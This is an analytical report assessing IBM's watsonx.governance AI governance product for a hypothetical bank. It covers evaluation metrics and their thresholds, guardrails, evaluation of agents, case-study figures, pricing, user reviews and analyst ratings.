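Even an accurate score is useful only if someone sets a sensible limit. On a page last updated in May 2025, IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric* puts the monitor's lower limit at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no score can fall below it. The Python kit's limit is stricter, at 0.7, and IBM's *Context Relevance Metric* gives the same default for context relevance, also with a word-matching method. A customer who tests in the kit and assumes that the monitor applies the same limit could see no faithfulness violations on the dashboard, however unfaithful the chatbot's answers are.

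No single limit is right for every application. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) recommends starting with the risks of the application and how much risk the people responsible will accept, then setting the limit statistically from examples with known answers. The bank could have staff grade a few hundred mortgage answers and see which limit separates the good from the bad, but if no limit does, it needs another metric.

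Monitoring is also more limited in languages other than English. According to IBM's *Evaluating generative AI output in multiple languages*, the multilingual measures for RAG are two comparisons with reference answers, plus the checks for personal data and abusive language. They do not include faithfulness, and the drift monitor in production supports only English. For a German-language chatbot, the bank would have to write reference answers or build its own check.

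### Scheduled checks and guardrails

By default, IBM schedules the chatbot's quality scores hourly, which is often enough to spot a gradual decline. But if the chatbot starts giving the wrong refund rule at 10:05, several customers may act on it before anyone gets an alert.

Guardrails work faster but detect different problems. In *Building Trustworthy, Dependable AI at Scale*, Sosa (2026) writes that the product's Guardrail Manager detects sensitive data, harmful content and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Staff can define a guardrail once and reuse it across use cases. Sosa's examples don't include unsupported answers, so a bank shouldn't assume that the guardrail would stop the refund error. The bank would also have to test how often the guardrail blocks harmless questions, an error that customers notice immediately.

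### Evaluating agents

If the bank replaces the chatbot with an agent that can also book appointments and start applications, it needs to evaluate more than the final answer. The Python kit lets developers apply a metric to a single message, a whole conversation or a sub-agent, a component that handles part of the job. By default, the kit measures faithfulness for each message. Every message could be faithful to the bank's documents while the conversation makes no progress, so the bank would want to evaluate the conversation too. Checking each sub-agent helps locate faults.

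IBM's *Agentic AI evaluation* describes functions that score an agent's document search for context relevance and its answers for faithfulness. Another function compares answers with known correct ones. IBM's *Tool Call Relevance Metric* uses a model to judge whether the agent's calls to other software are relevant. A relevant call can still do damage. For example, the agent might correctly decide to start an application but enter the wrong customer's income.

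IBM has added a more direct check to watsonx Orchestrate. In October 2026, Livingston announced simulated users and tests that verify which tools an agent calls and with what parameters. For an agent that changes customer records, this is better evidence than a judge's rating, although it covers only the situations the testers thought of.

### Risks without a metric

IBM's list of metrics omits some of the bank's most serious risks. If the bank changes its fees but forgets to update a document, the chatbot can repeat the old fee and still get a perfect faithfulness score. No listed metric measures whether customers understood the answer, or whether the loan officer who reviews refusals simply accepts the model's recommendation.

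The fairness metrics also don't cover the chatbot, because for language models they work only when the task is sorting text into categories. IBM's *Model Evaluation* lists social bias among 15 content-safety metrics, but checking an answer for biased language doesn't show whether the chatbot gives worse advice to customers who write in imperfect English.

Customers can fill some of these gaps by connecting their own functions. IBM's *Creating custom evaluations and metrics* explains how. The bank could track how often staff overturn the credit model's refusals, or have someone compare a sample of chatbot answers with the current price list every week. The bank would have to design those checks, collect the data and set the limits itself.

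## What customers, users and analysts report

A current IBM product page, *Govern smarter. Scale faster*, shows four results under the words "Proven at scale" without naming the customers. All four match figures in IBM's case studies, which are probably their source.

| Figure on the product page | What it refers to | Organisation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700+ AI use cases | Use cases governed | Infosys | watsonx.governance and Infosys's own tools |
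| 150% increase | "Operational efficiency", undefined | Infosys | watsonx.governance and Infosys's own tools |
| 62% reduction | Time to clear requests for IBM's own data | IBM | watsonx.governance and three other IBM products |
| 50% reduction | Internal audit fees | Navigator Gas | A Deloitte product built on OpenPages |

### Infosys

Infosys, a large IT services company, combined watsonx.governance with its own tools to manage its AI projects, according to IBM's *AI at scale* (2025). A review board approves use cases early in development. The system sorts them by risk and pre-fills parts of the compliance questionnaires. Low-risk tools skip the usual manual steps.

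The count of 2,700 use cases is the most useful figure because it suggests that the inventory can work for a company far larger than the bank. But IBM doesn't report how many of those use cases a person reviewed or how many the board rejected.

A 150% increase in efficiency should mean 2.5 times as much output, but IBM doesn't specify whether that is approvals per employee, projects per month or something else. It also doesn't describe what Infosys used before. Some of the gain may come from the fast track for low-risk tools, which Infosys could have set up with other software. IBM also reports "zero downtime" but doesn't state the period.

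Infosys and IBM sell this combination to other companies, so both benefit if the results look good.

### The 62% and the 50%

The 62% figure describes IBM's own privacy office, which handles requests from staff who want to use a data set, for example to train a model. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* (2025) estimates that processing times fell by 62% for IBM's own data and 58% for other parties' data over eight months, starting in early 2024. IBM attributes the gains partly to new standards for recording where data came from. The bank therefore can't use the figure to estimate how much faster it could approve a credit model.

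IBM is also careless with another number in this case. At the top of the page, it reports approving more than 2,000 "data sets and models" for possible reuse, but further down it gives the number as more than 1,000. On another product page, *Scale trusted AI with watsonx.governance*, IBM writes "more than 1000 models" and doesn't mention data sets.

The 50% figure has even less to do with AI governance. It comes from Navigator Gas, a shipping company that used Deloitte Sense, a GRC platform built on OpenPages, to comply with US financial reporting rules. OpenPages is the only IBM product listed in the case. IBM's *Navigating complex governance, risk and compliance at Navigator Gas* (2025) reports that internal audit fees fell by more than half after the company deployed the platform and set up its own risk and assurance team. If that team took over work that outside auditors used to do, fees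 would have fallen whatever software the company used, and its salary bill would have risen.

### Zurich, the US Open and Banco do Brasil

Zurich Insurance Group is the only customer with a named case study on the product page, and that case is also about OpenPages. According to IBM's *Risk at scale, governed with clarity* (2026), Zurich's risk department uses OpenPages to manage non-financial risks across the group. Pentos, a specialist firm, helped set it up without custom code. Zurich chose OpenPages partly because of IBM's plans for AI, and it intends to add AI features later. The case includes no measured results, and the Zurich manager quoted in it says "We're just starting that journey". It isn't evidence about governing AI models, though it could reassure a bank that wants OpenPages for ordinary risk management.

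IBM says the US Open tennis tournament used watsonx.governance, and claims that removing bias from tournament data raised "court fairness" from 71% to 82%. IBM doesn't define the term alongside this claim. If it is a ratio like disparate impact, which is a guess, the result rose from below the commonly used 80% threshold to just above it. IBM had earlier said the tournament would use the product to find bias and drift and to record facts about its models. IBM's *The US Open is a smarter business* (2024) describes how the tournament uses other watsonx products, for instance to store match data and write updates for fans.

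Banco do Brasil would be the closest comparison to the imaginary bank. IBM says watsonx.governance gave Banco do Brasil real-time monitoring and "proactive alerts", but provides no figures.

### Government approval, price and number of customers

On 1 April 2026, IBM (2026) announced that 11 of its products, including watsonx.governance, had received authorisation under FedRAMP, a US programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Agencies can run the product on AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon Web Services for government work, though IBM's *Services on AWS GovCloud* says that some watsonx features are missing there. The authorisation removes an obstacle to government sales, but it doesn't show how many agencies have bought the product. FedRAMP also doesn't test whether the product's fairness or faithfulness scores are accurate.

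IBM says the Essentials plan on IBM Cloud costs $0.60 per "resource unit", and one evaluation of a model uses one unit. Each evaluation of a language model covers at most 3,000 records. If every scheduled run counts as an evaluation, checking the mortgage chatbot hourly would use 8,760 units a year and cost $5,256, while checking it weekly would cost about $31. The bank could save a lot by choosing a schedule for each system instead of accepting the hourly default. A free plan allows up to three use cases, which is enough for a small trial.

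AWS lists a Standard plan at $42,000 for 12 months. It includes five use cases, 25 simultaneous users and 12,000 evaluations, and usage beyond those limits costs extra. Checking two systems every hour would exceed the evaluation limit, assuming each check counts as one evaluation. A bank with a few hundred AI systems would need a quote from IBM.

IBM gives no customer numbers or revenue for watsonx.governance in its case studies, product pages or announcements of analysts' ratings. Its competitor Credo AI quotes Michele Goetz, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as writing in 2025 that Credo AI had "the highest adoption rate by large global enterprises".

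### What users write in reviews

On 11 November 2026, G2's *IBM watsonx.governance Reviews* showed an average of 4.3 out of 5 from 88 reviews. On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, *IBM watsonx.governance as a software* had 66 reviews from an outside source, and the page for the cloud edition, *IBM watsonx.governance as a Service*, had 44. Neither page had any reviews from AWS's own customers. The outside reviews follow G2's format, with nearly identical questions, so they are probably largely the same reviews as those on G2, and adding the three totals would count many of them more than once.

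Reviewers mostly like having documentation, approvals and test results in one place, which saves them work before an audit. Their most common complaint is that the product is hard to set up and learn. G2 gives an average implementation time of four months. The bank may need longer, because six of the ten reviews G2 displays first come from businesses with 50 or fewer employees, and only one comes from a company with more than 1,000.

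The small businesses are also a reason to be cautious about the average. They are unlikely to buy a $42,000 plan, although some may have used the free one. One G2 reviewer gives "Pengangguran", Indonesian for "unemployed", as a job title. A reviewer on AWS praises "Coverage across 343+ categories", which doesn't describe watsonx.governance. Review sites and software companies sometimes offer gift cards for reviews. G2 calls its reviews "authentic and verified", but the displayed reviews don't show whether anyone rewarded the reviewers.

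One G2 reviewer said that models on Amazon SageMaker had to be configured manually, with unclear instructions, that costs rose sharply in production, and that pages loaded slowly when the inventory held many use cases. Reviewers on AWS also mention high prices and slow loading.

Another reviewer on AWS ran 20 evaluations in one day and found that the factsheet had kept only the latest result and the daily trend chart showed a single dot. This fits IBM's description of factsheets. The reviewer also had to match each answer to its reference text by hand because the downloaded file left out the reference text. A validator at the bank who wants to compare 20 versions of the chatbot's prompt can expect the same problems unless IBM has since fixed them.

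*The IBM watsonx.governance advantage* (2025), an anonymous review on TrustRadius, describes a pilot of the product on a model that forecasts how much scrap steel a manufacturer can reuse each quarter. The company later also used the product for models of supply chain risk, and the reviewer gave it 9 out of 10. This is only one account, but it describes a real task and doesn't come from an IBM case study.

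*IBM watsonx.governance*, a page on the research firm Gartner's customer review site, has only four reviews. It shows an overall score of 4.5 from two ratings, but the four reviews gave 4, 5, 3 and 5 stars, an average of 4.25. The three-star review is the most useful. The reviewer, a product manager at a very large services company, wrote in May 2026 that the product worked well with IBM's own agents, but that connecting agents from ServiceNow, SAP and Microsoft was "painful" and needed many manual workarounds. The reviewer also had to go through several IBM teams to get answers, and described the product as a collection of separate ones. IBM did build it from separate products, and this customer still noticed the divisions between them two and a half years after the launch.

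### How analysts rate it

Analysts are much more positive. In June 2026, Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that rates vendors on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. Gartner calls vendors that do well on both "Leaders". According to OneTrust, a competitor, IBM ranks highest of the 13 vendors on both measures. This account is credible because OneTrust has no obvious reason to flatter IBM.

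The other Leaders are ServiceNow and Truyo, which has confirmed its placement (Truyo, 2026). Holistic AI is the only Challenger. OneTrust, ModelOp, Airia, Credo AI and Monitaur are Visionaries, which Gartner rates higher for vision than for execution. SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot are Niche Players.

A leading product in this market may still be immature. Gartner, as quoted by Holistic AI, found that more than 100 vendors advertise AI governance features but "few products meet the comprehensive needs" of large organisations.

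On its registration page for the *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*, IBM repeats Gartner's praise for oversight across a system's life, integration with governance, risk and compliance (GRC) and built-in risk controls, but doesn't repeat any cautions. A Magic Quadrant normally lists both strengths and cautions for each vendor, so the bank should get the full report and read the cautions first.

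IBM says it was also a Leader in the Forrester Wave for AI governance in the third quarter of 2025. Forrester scored 10 providers on 19 criteria covering their current products and strategies, according to Collibra, one of the 10. Credo AI was also a Leader and received the highest possible score on 12 criteria. Monitaur was a "Strong Performer" and a "Customer Favorite", and received top marks for flexible and transparent pricing. IBM's announcement doesn't include the company's scores or any criticism.

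The research firm IDC named IBM a Leader in two reports. One covers software for evaluating generative AI and dates from 2025, according to IBM. The other covers unified AI governance platforms and dates from December 2025, according to Dataiku, which was also named a Leader. IBM explains that IDC scores a vendor's current products and business separately from its strategy for the next three to five years. IBM uses the words "We believe" to introduce the list of strengths it publishes with this result, so the list is IBM's view rather than IDC's assessment.

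These ratings depend heavily on the criteria each firm uses. Forrester rated Credo AI a Leader in 2025, and Gartner rated it a Visionary less than a year later. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) lists 13 capabilities, including discovery of AI systems, workflows, audit trails, interoperability and ease of implementation. The accuracy of drift, fairness or faithfulness scores is not among them.

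Analysts usually rely on vendor briefings, demonstrations, questionnaires and conversations with customers. For its 2025 report on data governance software, Forrester spent six months assessing product capabilities, strategy and customer feedback. Gartner draws on vendor briefings, client conversations and peer reviews, and states that no third party influences its findings. Ashoori and Byrd reproduce Gartner's notice that its publications are opinions, not "statements of fact". The analysts' methods can show whether a feature exists and whether customers are satisfied, but analysts don't normally plant known errors in a working chatbot and count the alerts.

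### Ease of use and other companies' models

Users and IBM see value in connecting AI records to GRC, and so does Gartner, according to IBM's summary. This connection is probably the best reason for a bank that already runs OpenPages to choose watsonx.governance. A bank with another GRC system would have to connect that system to watsonx.governance or move its records.

Reviewers disagree about ease of use. IBM advertises the product as "Ranked #1 for user experience" based on a 2025 iF design award. Some G2 reviewers call the interface intuitive, but others find it crowded and hard to navigate. One reviewer on AWS suggests separate dashboards for risk officers, who need a summary, and data scientists, who need the metrics. Forrester gave Credo AI 5 out of 5 for its interface, but the bank can't compare the two without IBM's score.

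Accounts conflict more seriously over support for other vendors' models. IBM offers governance for models on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI (*Governing AI models in watsonx.governance*) and promises to work across vendors "without lock-in" (*watsonx.governance*). Several reviewers praise this support, while others describe manual configuration and too few connectors. Both groups can be right, because listing an outside model in the inventory is much easier than sending its live traffic to the monitors. The bank should therefore start its trial with the call centre's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, and record how many days its engineers need to get the first reliable score.
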